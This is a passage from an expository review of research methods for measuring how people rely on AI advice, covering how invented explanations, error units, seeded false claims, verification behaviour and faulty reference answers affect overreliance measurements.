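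When the AI was right but the photographs were incorrect, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often than when the photographs were correct. For experts, the drop was 16 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

These drops show the problem with coding faulty support as wrong advice. Under that coding, a non-expert who rejected a correct identification because of mismatched photographs would count as resisting wrong advice. The 26-point drop would look like better judgement, even though more people misidentified the bird.

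Morrison and colleagues avoided this by calculating RAIR and RSR separately for each kind of explanation. They also combined the differences in RAIR and RSR into a single score for how much explanations deceive people. For experts who saw photographs, the score is √(0.16² + 0.28²), or 0.32. This score is harder to interpret because squaring removes the signs, so a benefit of correct explanations when the AI was right and a harm when the AI was wrong both raise it.

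Faulty sentences made less difference than faulty photographs. The gap was nine points in RSR among experts and three points in RAIR among non-experts, and neither was significant. One false detail in an otherwise accurate sentence may be easy to miss, or may not matter much. The experiment can't show whether either is true, because it treated a sentence with one false detail the same as one that was false throughout. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly notes that research in this area has not established what happens as explanations become gradually less correct. The experiment's groups were also small. Only 25 non-experts saw example photographs, which gives at most 75 answers for each combination.

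Invented support can also do harm after the decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a follow-up by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both during the task and when they later worked alone. Someone who accepts a right answer for an invented reason may apply that reason again, and a study that scores only the recommendation won't detect this.

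### One invented claim out of ten

Researchers must also choose what unit to count as an error, such as a single claim or the whole recommendation. Suppose an AI advises the loan officer to approve an application and supports this with ten claims. Nine are true, but the landlord's reference is invented. The applicant later repays the loan, so the recommendation was right.

| Unit | Number of units | Number wrong | Error rate |
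|---|---|---|---|
| Single claim | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Recommended action | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the officer approves the loan, she has overrelied when the unit is the whole answer and relied appropriately when it is the recommended action. When the unit is the claim, her approval doesn't show whether she overrelied, because it doesn't show which of the ten claims she believed.

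The invented claim may not affect the decision. One way to check is to delete it and see whether the rest of the answer still justifies approving the loan. An invented reference wouldn't matter if the lender ignores references. But if the invented claim was the only evidence of the applicant's income, the rest of the answer wouldn't justify approval, and the officer would have approved a good loan without real evidence of income. The test can fail when an answer contains several invented claims. For example, if two proofs of income are made up, each would seem unnecessary because deleting it leaves the other in place.

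Error rates for whole answers also rise with length. If each claim has a chance p of being invented, independently of the others, then:

share of n-claim answers with at least one invention = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an answer with one claim is faulty 1% of the time, an answer with ten claims about 10% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims 39% of the time. A system that gives long answers therefore looks worse than one that gives short answers, even if their claims are equally reliable. Counting errors per claim creates the opposite problem. If the AI added ten obvious truths to its answer about the loan, its error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, even though the landlord's reference would still be fabricated.

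It isn't always clear what counts as a single claim. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) cite a test in which ChatGPT gave five references for its statements about biology. None of the titles existed, but the identification numbers belonged to real papers on other subjects. Each reference could count as one false claim, or as a false title attached to a real number.

The measured rate also depends on how judgements are combined. *Proxona* counted a whole response as a hallucination if either evaluator flagged it. Suppose each evaluator had flagged ten of the 203 responses and they had agreed on six. Fourteen responses would then have at least one flag, giving a rate of 6.9%, compared with 3.0% if both evaluators had to agree. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues used the opposite kind of rule, under which one relevant condition was enough for an answer to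 pass. An answer with one good suggestion and nine bad ones would pass under that rule, but it would fail if a single fault were enough to reject it.

### Personas that answer anyway

The choice of unit matters less when the only right response is that there is no answer. Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, studied such a case with personas, fictional characters that designers use to represent groups of customers. Their system grouped survey answers from about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes to AI, and used a language model to let people chat with a character representing one of the groups.

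The 54 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, played employees of an AI company who had to answer seven questions about the persona. One question asked how the persona felt about the use of generative AI in social media writing, but the survey contained nothing on this. Participants could choose "oppose", "not sure", "favor", "refuse" or "no answer", and only "no answer" was correct.

Coding a fabrication as wrong advice makes sense here. The question is about what the data show, and they show nothing on this point, so any substantive reply is unfaithful, baseless and wrong. Even if a new survey later confirmed the system's reply that the group was in favour, the reply would still have been wrong about the data.

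Even so, Kaate and colleagues obtained two quite different counts. The system failed to mention that it lacked data in 15 of the 54 sessions, and 11 of those users answered wrongly. It gave what the researchers judged a plausible answer in 28 sessions, and 16 of those users answered wrongly. According to their description of the method, the second group excluded replies in which the system admitted that it couldn't answer, but half of the 28 replies included such an admission.

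The published counts make it possible to separate these mixed replies from the rest:

| The system's reply | Users | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had no data, and stopped there | 25 | 1 (4%) |
| Said it had no data, but gave a plausible answer as well | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Gave a plausible answer without mentioning the lack of data | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

The headline figure of 57% of users accepting a fabricated answer is an average of the two middle rows. Admitting that the data were missing seems to have helped many users, but much less when other material surrounded the admission. The evidence is limited because the groups are small and the system's behaviour varied on its own rather than by random assignment. Users' wording may also have affected which reply they got.

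Some of the "fabricated" material was probably real. In one mixed reply, the system reported that 72% of the group wanted social media companies to put accurate decisions first, then said that the survey had no specific responses on generative AI in social media writing. The same figure appears in a reply to another user, so it most likely came from the survey. If so, the system had given a real finding that didn't address the user's question.

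The answer options create another difficulty. Kaate and colleagues counted "not sure" as wrong because it attributes an opinion to the persona. But one user said aloud that the persona had "no specific information so I'm not sure". If that user then ticked "not sure", the wrong answers would include one from somebody who had noticed the gap in the data but chosen the wrong option to report it.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

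Writers on AI disagree about what to call invented output. Hicks and colleagues object to "hallucination" because it suggests that a language model perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They also object to "confabulation", which the journalist Benj Edwards preferred. In psychology, confabulation means filling a memory gap with an invention, without intending to deceive. Both words imply that something unusual happens when the output is false, but Hicks and colleagues argue that a model generates true and false sentences in the same way, by predicting likely text.

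"ChatGPT is bullshit" proposes the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. In the paper's terms, hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit doesn't. The paper argues confidently that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. It is more tentative about the hard kind, which requires the system to have something like intentions.

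Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, "need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing; the fault is "not what it is like, but how it was made" (quoted in indi.ca's *How ChatGPT Is A Bullshit Artist*).

Other philosophers reject the term "bullshit". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that none of these metaphors helps people understand chatbots' factual errors. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Hicks and colleagues' case has implausible implications, and that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education.

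Because of this dispute, anyone measuring reliance has to decide whether to label content by how it was produced or only by whether it is false. The claim that the applicant has two children is a good test, because the AI invented it and it happens to be true.

If researchers label content according to the generating process that Hicks and colleagues describe, the claim is bullshit, but so is everything else the model generates, including its accurate statement about the car loan. The error rate would be 100%, and the share of bad advice that people follow would equal the share of all advice that they follow. Hicks and colleagues were arguing about how much confidence the system deserves as a whole, not proposing a coding scheme, and their argument could be correct without helping anyone sort one answer from another. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for concepts that pick out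 specific types of problematic output, and researchers need such concepts too.

If they label content only by whether it is false, the claim about the children is right advice, and the officer who believes it has relied on the AI appropriately. That seems too generous. The system would have made the claim just as confidently if the applicant had no children, and the officer had no more reason to believe it than she would have had in that case. Under the strategy-graded standard, by which people are judged on the evidence available to them, she was right only by luck.

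*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models make up details about their users, shows that luck can affect whether a made-up detail is false. Its test users include 72 generated characters, each with 15 attributes such as age, diet and pets. Each character tells the AI three facts, which reveal an occupation and one or two other attributes, leaving at least 12 unmentioned. Some characters fit the stereotype of their occupation, and others are designed to defy it. Suppose a model hears that a user is a librarian and assumes she has a cat. The guess could be true of a stereotypical librarian and false of another, even though the model made it in the same way for both. If researchers counted only false guesses, they could lower the model's error rate by including more stereotypical characters.

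A narrower label, based on where a claim came from, avoids both problems. Researchers can check whether anything the system was given supports the claim, rather than whether the system cares about truth. This works well when the material is limited, such as a loan file, a survey or a list of revealed facts. It works less well for general knowledge, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a model learned a fact in training or guessed it.

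Counting all unsupported claims as wrong advice, rather than only the false ones, can change the measured reliance even when people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an AI makes 100 unsupported claims, of which 60 happen to be true, and a loan officer accepts 42 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. She has accepted 50% of the false claims (20 of 40) but 62% of the unsupported ones (62 of 100). A lender who wants to know how much false information reached its decisions needs the 50% figure. A lender deciding whether its staff can safely use the system also needs the 62% figure, because fewer of the next 100 unsupported claims may be true.

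The two labels rarely conflict over invented citations. Citing a case implies that it exists, and a made-up name will seldom match a real case that supports the point. The labels conflict most over facts that are easy to guess correctly, such as whether someone has children.

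## Tracking false claims through conversations and written work

The usual experiment compares a person's answers before and after the AI's advice. Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot for help writing a report on a bakery that wants a loan. She hasn't written anything yet, so there is no initial answer to compare with the final one. The advice is spread across a dozen replies, and later ones may contradict earlier ones. One reply gives the wrong opening year for the bakery, 2009 instead of 2019. The officer might copy this into her report, soften it to "long established", look it up or ignore it.

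Researchers can't calculate a switch rate here, because the officer had no view about the date until the chatbot mentioned it. They could ask her to write the whole report alone first, but then she would have little reason to use the chatbot.

Errors are easier to trace to the AI in open-ended work than in answers to yes-or-no questions, where people often reach the AI's wrong answer by themselves. Few people would independently come up with a specific false detail, such as 2009 as the year of an event, so if it appears in their report, it almost certainly came from the chatbot. Researchers can therefore seed false claims in a chatbot's replies and look for them in the finished work. But finding a claim there doesn't show whether the person believed it, doubted it or tried to check it.

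### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that experiments often treat as one. Scepticism means recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against at least one other source. Reliance means that the response affects the person's decision. People can doubt a claim without checking it, check it without finding the mistake, or reject it without checking it.

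Nearly all the studies in their review measure reliance, while the earlier steps, scepticism and verification, are mostly guessed at. They code all 18 listed studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism, with none examining all three. Even this coding is generous, because one of the two studies coded for scepticism, an experiment on nutrition decisions, recorded how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were. Both are outcomes rather than signs of doubt.

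It is risky to infer the earlier steps from the outcome. If fewer seeded false claims end up in people's reports after a warning, people may have checked more claims, or they may have used less of the chatbot's text without checking any of it.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

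### Twelve routes from the chatbot to the report

The false opening date can reach the officer's report, or fail to reach it, in many ways:

| | Report says 2009 | Report gives no date, or says "long established" | Report says 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never doubts the date | She copies it and believes it | She believes it but cuts it to save space | She copies 2019 from the loan file without noticing the conflict |
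| She doubts it but doesn't check | She has no time | She plays safe | She trusts her own memory |
| She checks but misses the error | She looks up another bakery with the same name | She finds no date and plays safe | She finds no date and trusts her own memory |
| She checks and finds the error | She forgets to change the report | She decides that the date doesn't matter | She corrects it |

The finished report shows which date she used, but not what she noticed or believed. If she wrote 2009, she may believe the date, doubt it, feel surer of it after a failed check, or know that it is false. If she wrote 2019, she may have caught the error or never noticed it.

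The middle column is the hardest to interpret. The officer who cut the date to save space still believes it, and she may recommend the loan partly because the bakery seems to have survived so long. If so, the false claim affected her decision, which counts as reliance under Blanchard and colleagues' definition, even though the claim appears nowhere in her report.

### Counting false claims in finished work

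In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to link what people do during a task to the errors in their final work. They gave 77 people, recruited from two universities, a GPT-4 chatbot primed with plausible falsehoods. Participants had 15 minutes for each task.

| Task | Errors in the chatbot's replies | Overreliance score |
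|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it, rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appeared in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that appeared in the plan |

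The chatbot defended its errors if participants challenged them. In the moon scenario, it ranked a box of matches third, while the experts ranked the matches last.

The ranking task is the only one with a baseline, because each participant ranked one set of items with the chatbot and the other without it. Liu and colleagues measured how many places each item was from its position in the experts' ranking and averaged this over the 12 items they scored. The overreliance score is a person's average error with the chatbot minus their average error without it. Someone who copied the chatbot's moon ranking would be 6.25 places out on average, so their score would be 3.25 if they were three places out when working alone, but only 1.25 if they were five places out. Among people who copy everything, the score is therefore highest for those who do best alone.

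The rescaling makes the score harder to interpret because it sets the lowest difference in the sample to 0 and the highest to 1. If the differences ran from −1 to 4 places, someone who did equally well with and without the chatbot would score 0.2, which looks like mild overreliance.

The other two scores are simpler, but they divide by all the errors the researchers prepared rather than the errors each participant saw. The travel chatbot gave its false details when participants asked about the relevant topics. Suppose one participant sees five of the 20 false details and copies all five into her plan, while another sees all 20 and copies five. Both score 25%, although the first accepted every false detail she saw and the second accepted only a quarter. Recording which false details each participant saw would solve this problem.

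Researchers also need a rule for scoring softened claims. If a summary repeats three of the 11 altered facts outright and softens four others, its score is 27% if only outright repetitions count and 64% if softened ones count too. Length also affects the score, since a very short summary has room for few errors of any kind.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to count the errors in the travel plans. Checking a plan for 20 known falsehoods is easier than judging whether it is accurate, but a model can still miss a reworded claim. Having people score a sample of the plans would show how often this happens.

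### Copying, reading and returning to the chatbot

A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Liu and colleagues divided these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They found 154 groups and kept 54 in which the average overreliance score held up on data they had set aside. Of these, 18 were associated with especially high or low scores. The researchers then examined typical examples and described five patterns:

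| Behaviour | Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copy-and-pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolling through the task page near the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Switching back to it for each item | Reading its reply, then ranking the items in one go |
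| Editing | Summary | Quick scrolling, then pasting a long passage | Placing the cursor precisely and changing small pieces of text |
| Pausing before a new prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then a follow-up question | Not found |

Copying, which seems the most obvious sign of overreliance, overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to predict. A false claim raises the score only if it reaches the final plan, and pasting is the easiest way to put it there. The score also ignores true claims, so it can't show whether heavy copiers were worse at spotting errors or used more of the chatbot's text overall. People may also copy a claim without believing it. The loan officer might paste a paragraph into her draft as a reminder to check it later.

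Scrolling is weaker evidence of reading. The extension recorded movement on the page and periods without input, but these records don't show whether a person was reading carefully or looking away from the screen. In the summary task, some groups with unremarkable overreliance scores also scrolled early.

The pause before a follow-up question is more surprising, because it looks like scepticism. Nine participants paused and then asked a follow-up question, and these questions included an objection that there is no air on the moon. One participant said they had argued with the chatbot and "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed a problem but failed to consult an outside source. However, participants were meant to do the ranking task without outside information, so they could ask only the chatbot.

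Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. The patterns also come from different tasks. Frequent switching to the chatbot was associated with high scores when people ranked items, but it might be a sign of careful checking when people compare a summary with its source.

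### Asking the same chatbot again

Follow-up questions can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud, for 48 attempts in all. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 attempts, and the participant's final answer matched it in nine of those. The researchers did not plant any of these errors.

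Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Repetition adds no independent evidence, so asking the same chatbot again is at best a weak check.

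### Opening a source

Researchers can track verification more directly when answers include links to sources, because they can record whether a person opens one. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants couldn't search the web themselves and received no feedback.

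| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so many people in the study probably already favoured the wrong answer. The differences between rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

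Most participants could not have found the errors by reading the sources, because 189 of the 308 never opened one. Participants opened a source in only about 26% of the trials that offered one. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, participants who opened one still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't.

The 13-point difference may also overstate or understate the effect of opening a source, because participants chose whether to open one. Across all trials with wrong answers, accuracy was about 27% with sources and 19.5% without. If opening a source explained all of this gain, it would have to have raised accuracy by about 32 points, from about 5% to 37%, in the quarter of trials where participants opened one. It seems more likely that the links also affected some people who never opened them.

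Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so participants could catch those errors without leaving the page. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. This comparison covers only three questions with inconsistent explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether participants who accepted an inconsistent explanation's answer missed the contradiction or saw it and followed Theta anyway.

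### When checking is easy, or leads to the same mistake

How often people check depends partly on how much effort it takes. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The two evidence documents for each claim were on the same page, in boxes that opened with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three people never opened any. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong and 73.4% of the time when it was right.

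Explanations seemed to reduce checking. Among participants who saw no real explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. The three groups still used wrong verdicts about equally often, which suggests that opening documents isn't a reliable measure of successful verification. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing to "do more research", which expresses doubt but doesn't require finding an error.

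People can check an AI's answers diligently and still accept its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people consult any website or other AI tool while answering six questions. A chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 did so on none, so an average number of visits would describe few of them.

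The number of ordinary websites that people visited did not predict their accuracy. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose each of the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when an earlier study had shown this in bottlenose dolphins. Many web pages make the same claim about elephants, so a quick search could seem to confirm the error. Someone trying to verify the answer this way may end up more convinced of it than before.

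Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. This suggests the difference may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI's opinion rather than from the opinion itself. The extension also recorded only which tab was active, so it couldn't show what people read, and some may have searched in another window.

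### Noticing an error and keeping it

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring scepticism separately from reliance. Its 180 participants each used a chatbot to plan three everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock or booking a group dinner. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each plan had three paragraphs, one for each part of the decision, and each part had a fixed requirement. Two of each participant's three plans broke one requirement.

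In one plan, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether the participant wanted to install it herself, then recommended a lock that suited her preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

Participants who answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the plans (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% against 39%). Part of this 13-point gap is unrelated to the errors. Participants who weren't asked clarifying questions more often requested changes because they wanted something different, and any request counted as not accepting the plan. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraph rather than the whole plan, the gap shrank to nine points (66% against 57%) and could have been due to chance.

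The location of the error gives clearer evidence. Among participants who answered the questions, 72% kept the faulty paragraph when it concerned a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, and 59% when it concerned the part the chatbot had not asked about. They described the error in a written request 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. They may have felt that the chatbot had already dealt with the topics it asked about. But the paragraphs on those topics also reflected their preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting what they wanted.

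At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it:

| What participants said afterwards | Faulty plans | Kept the faulty paragraph | Had described the error in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 4% |

When participants were only vaguely suspicious, they kept the faulty paragraph about as often as when they had noticed nothing. This supports treating scepticism as a separate step, because an experiment that measured only suspicion would have greatly overestimated how well people protected themselves. Participants kept the paragraph far less often when they noticed the specific error, but they still kept it in about a quarter of these cases. Some may have decided that a two-week wait was acceptable, particularly as they weren't really buying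 a lock.

The answers also depend on memory. People can easily believe they noticed an error once somebody has pointed it out, which may be why 28% of those who claimed to have noticed it had never described it. A few people said they had noticed nothing, although they had described the error in writing earlier.

Zheng and colleagues also counted how often participants opened the sources for each plan, but in this experiment the count is a poor measure of whether they were looking in the right place. Opening the sources would not reveal the error, because every paragraph reported its sources accurately. Participants had to compare the plan with the list of requirements, which was already on the screen, so they could find the error without opening any sources. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted a source, so the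 researchers used only broken requirements in the main experiment.

### Finding out what people believe

Asking people about their doubts while they work would avoid some of the problems of memory, but it could also change what they do. In pilot tests by Liu and colleagues, people asked to think aloud either stopped talking or had to work harder. Participants in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but people may well check more carefully when a researcher is watching.

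Researchers can instead test people's beliefs after the work is finished. Vicente and Matute did something similar when they switched off their AI and found that people kept making its mistakes. The loan officer's report might leave out the bakery's opening date or give the right one, but if she says a week later, without the chatbot, that the bakery opened in 2009, she has still come to believe the false claim.

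## Labelling advice wrong when the right answer is uncertain

Researchers who plant an error in a chatbot's reply, such as a false opening date, know that it is wrong. When a chatbot makes its own mistakes, researchers have to identify them, usually by comparing the advice with a reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, they count people who accept good advice as overrelying and people who reject it as having caught an error. Counts of overreliance also depend on the assumptions behind the reference answers, such as that each question has one right answer for everybody.

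### Advice that is hard to label

Some reference answers go out of date. An answer key from 2020 would list China as the most populous country, so a researcher still using it would mark a chatbot wrong for naming India. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that the labels in AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stay frozen after release, and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Putting a date in the question helps, as in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an experiment on AI advice that asked which of two countries had the larger population in 2025.

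Whether an approximate answer counts as right depends on how much error researchers allow. If an AI puts an applicant's monthly income at $4,000 when it is $4,130, the answer is right if they allow a 5% error and wrong if they allow 1%. In their bean-counting task, Bo and colleagues avoided this choice by comparing the advice with the participant's own first estimate. But under that rule, the same advice can count as helpful for one person and unhelpful for another.

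Forecasts are difficult to label right or wrong because each case has only one outcome. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, and 70 of them repay. The forecasts match what happened to the group, but a researcher who scores each one by its own outcome will label 30 of them wrong. A loan officer who lent to all 100 would then appear to have followed wrong advice 30 times, although a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. A low repayment rate across the whole group, such as 50 of the 100, would be better evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

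A true statement can still mislead. If a bakery's sales fell from $200,000 to $100,000 and then recovered to $140,000 last year, an officer who reads only that sales rose 40% last year may think the business is thriving. Framing can also affect opinions. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which chatbot summaries of historical events with a conservative framing made readers' opinions more conservative on average, mainly among readers who already leaned that way. Checking each sentence for false claims wouldn't measure this influence.

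Advice can also do harm by leaving something out. Suppose an AI recommends a sensible antibiotic but doesn't mention a test that the patient urgently needs. A doctor who follows this advice has accepted nothing wrong, yet her plan may harm the patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases based on real requests for specialist advice and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A count of the false statements that doctors accept would miss nearly all of these omissions.

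To label an omission, researchers have to decide what a complete answer contains. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Researchers also have to decide which omissions matter. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical answers, scores them by how urgent the missing help is, so dangerous omissions count for more than harmless ones.

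Other advice suits some people but not others. Using savings to pay off a mortgage may be wise for somebody with a secure job but ruinous for somebody about to lose theirs, so no reference answer can cover both. Moral advice may have no reference answer at all. If a chatbot advises a woman to tell her dying father a painful truth, researchers have no record to check the advice against, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about what she should do.

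### When experts disagree

Researchers often ask experts for the reference answers, particularly in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors had judged whether a chatbot's reply to a health question met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, if a researcher had used only one doctor's judgement as the label, the other doctor would have disagreed with it more than a fifth of the time.

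Missing information seems to explain some of this disagreement. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain but the question was clear, they disagreed in only 13.4%, perhaps because doctors who don't know the answer can still agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Clearer questions would probably make some labels more reliable, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

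The doctors agreed most about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad. This is partly because a reply that nearly everybody approves of leaves little room for disagreement, but some of the pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for that. The pattern is a problem for experiments on wrong advice, because researchers can easily label absurd errors but learn little from them about whether people catch plausible ones, which experts are more likely to dispute.

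Even one expert may not give the same answer twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category. When pathologists looked again at biopsies they had classed as atypia, they repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time. If researchers used one pathologist's diagnosis as the reference answer, they might classify a doctor who accepted an AI's reading of such a biopsy as overrelying or as relying appropriately, depending on which of the pathologist's two readings they used.

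Written guidelines are an alternative to individual judgement, but they don't settle every case. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects real treatment outcomes, compared 985 clinical grading criteria from the HealthBench Professional benchmark with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria and contradicted 28. They didn't address another 67, and for the remaining nine they noted a lack of evidence or consensus.

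### How a few wrong labels change the result

Suppose people follow 50% of wrong advice and 90% of right advice, and researchers mislabel 5% of each. If 20 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, researchers label 19 of them as wrong, along with four of the 80 right pieces. On average, people follow 9.5 of those 19 and 3.6 of those four. The measured rate of following wrong advice is therefore 13.1 ÷ 23, or about 57%, instead of 50%.

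In general, if e is the AI's error rate, f and g are the shares of wrong and right advice that people follow, and m is the share of labels that are wrong in each direction:

measured f = [e × (1 − m) × f + (1 − e) × m × g] ÷ [e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × m]

| Wrong advice per 100 | Labelled wrong | Labelled wrong but actually right | Measured following of "wrong" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 52% |
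| 20 | 23 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 70% |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 79% |

People behave the same way in every row. The distortion grows because the AI makes fewer real errors, while the amount of right advice labelled wrong does not fall. When the AI errs 5% of the time, half of the advice labelled wrong is right, so the measured rate is 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%. A researcher who tested successive versions of an AI as its error rate fell from 20% to 2% might conclude that its users had become much more gullible.

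The measured rate of following right advice stays between 88% and 90% throughout, because the few errors that researchers mislabel as right are a small share of all the advice labelled right. But researchers usually use the gap between this rate and the rate for wrong advice as evidence that people can tell the two apart. When five pieces of advice in 100 are wrong, the measured gap is about 20 points, while the true gap is 40.

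This suggests that researchers could correct the problem with fairly little work by rechecking only the advice labelled wrong. If the AI errs 5% of the time, they would recheck fewer than ten pieces in every 100. Removing the 4.75 that are actually right would bring the measured rate back to 50%. The researchers would still miss one error in every 400 pieces, among the advice labelled right, but this would affect the result only if people treated those errors differently from the rest.

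### Label errors gather among apparent AI errors

The calculation assumes that label errors occur at random and that people treat mislabelled advice as they treat other correct advice. In practice, label errors cluster on certain questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to 12 language models. All 12 answered 1,448 of them correctly, and all 12 missed 107. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked many of the answer keys. It found fault with the keys for 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed, but with none of the 60 it checked that every model answered correctly.

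The auditor judged 18 of the 65 faulty keys wrong, one outdated and 24 ambiguous, and put the other 22 in a category for alternative answers. One of the 107 questions is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well people manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of stroke patients' outcomes. The key's answer is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no". A doctor who accepted their answer would count as overrelying, although "no" may be defensible.

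These findings matter most when researchers deliberately choose questions that an AI gets wrong. In an experiment built from the 107 questions, 61% of the supposedly wrong advice would be marked wrong by a doubtful key. The problem also affects experiments that use a good model's natural errors. The best of the 12 models answered 88.3% of the questions correctly by the original keys, so it missed about 360, including all 107. The 65 questions with doubtful keys alone therefore make up about 18% of its apparent mistakes.

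Removing the doubtful questions did not change the models' ranking, because a wrong answer in the key lowers all the models' scores equally when none of them matches it. An answer key can therefore be good enough for comparing models but not for measuring how often people follow the models' errors.

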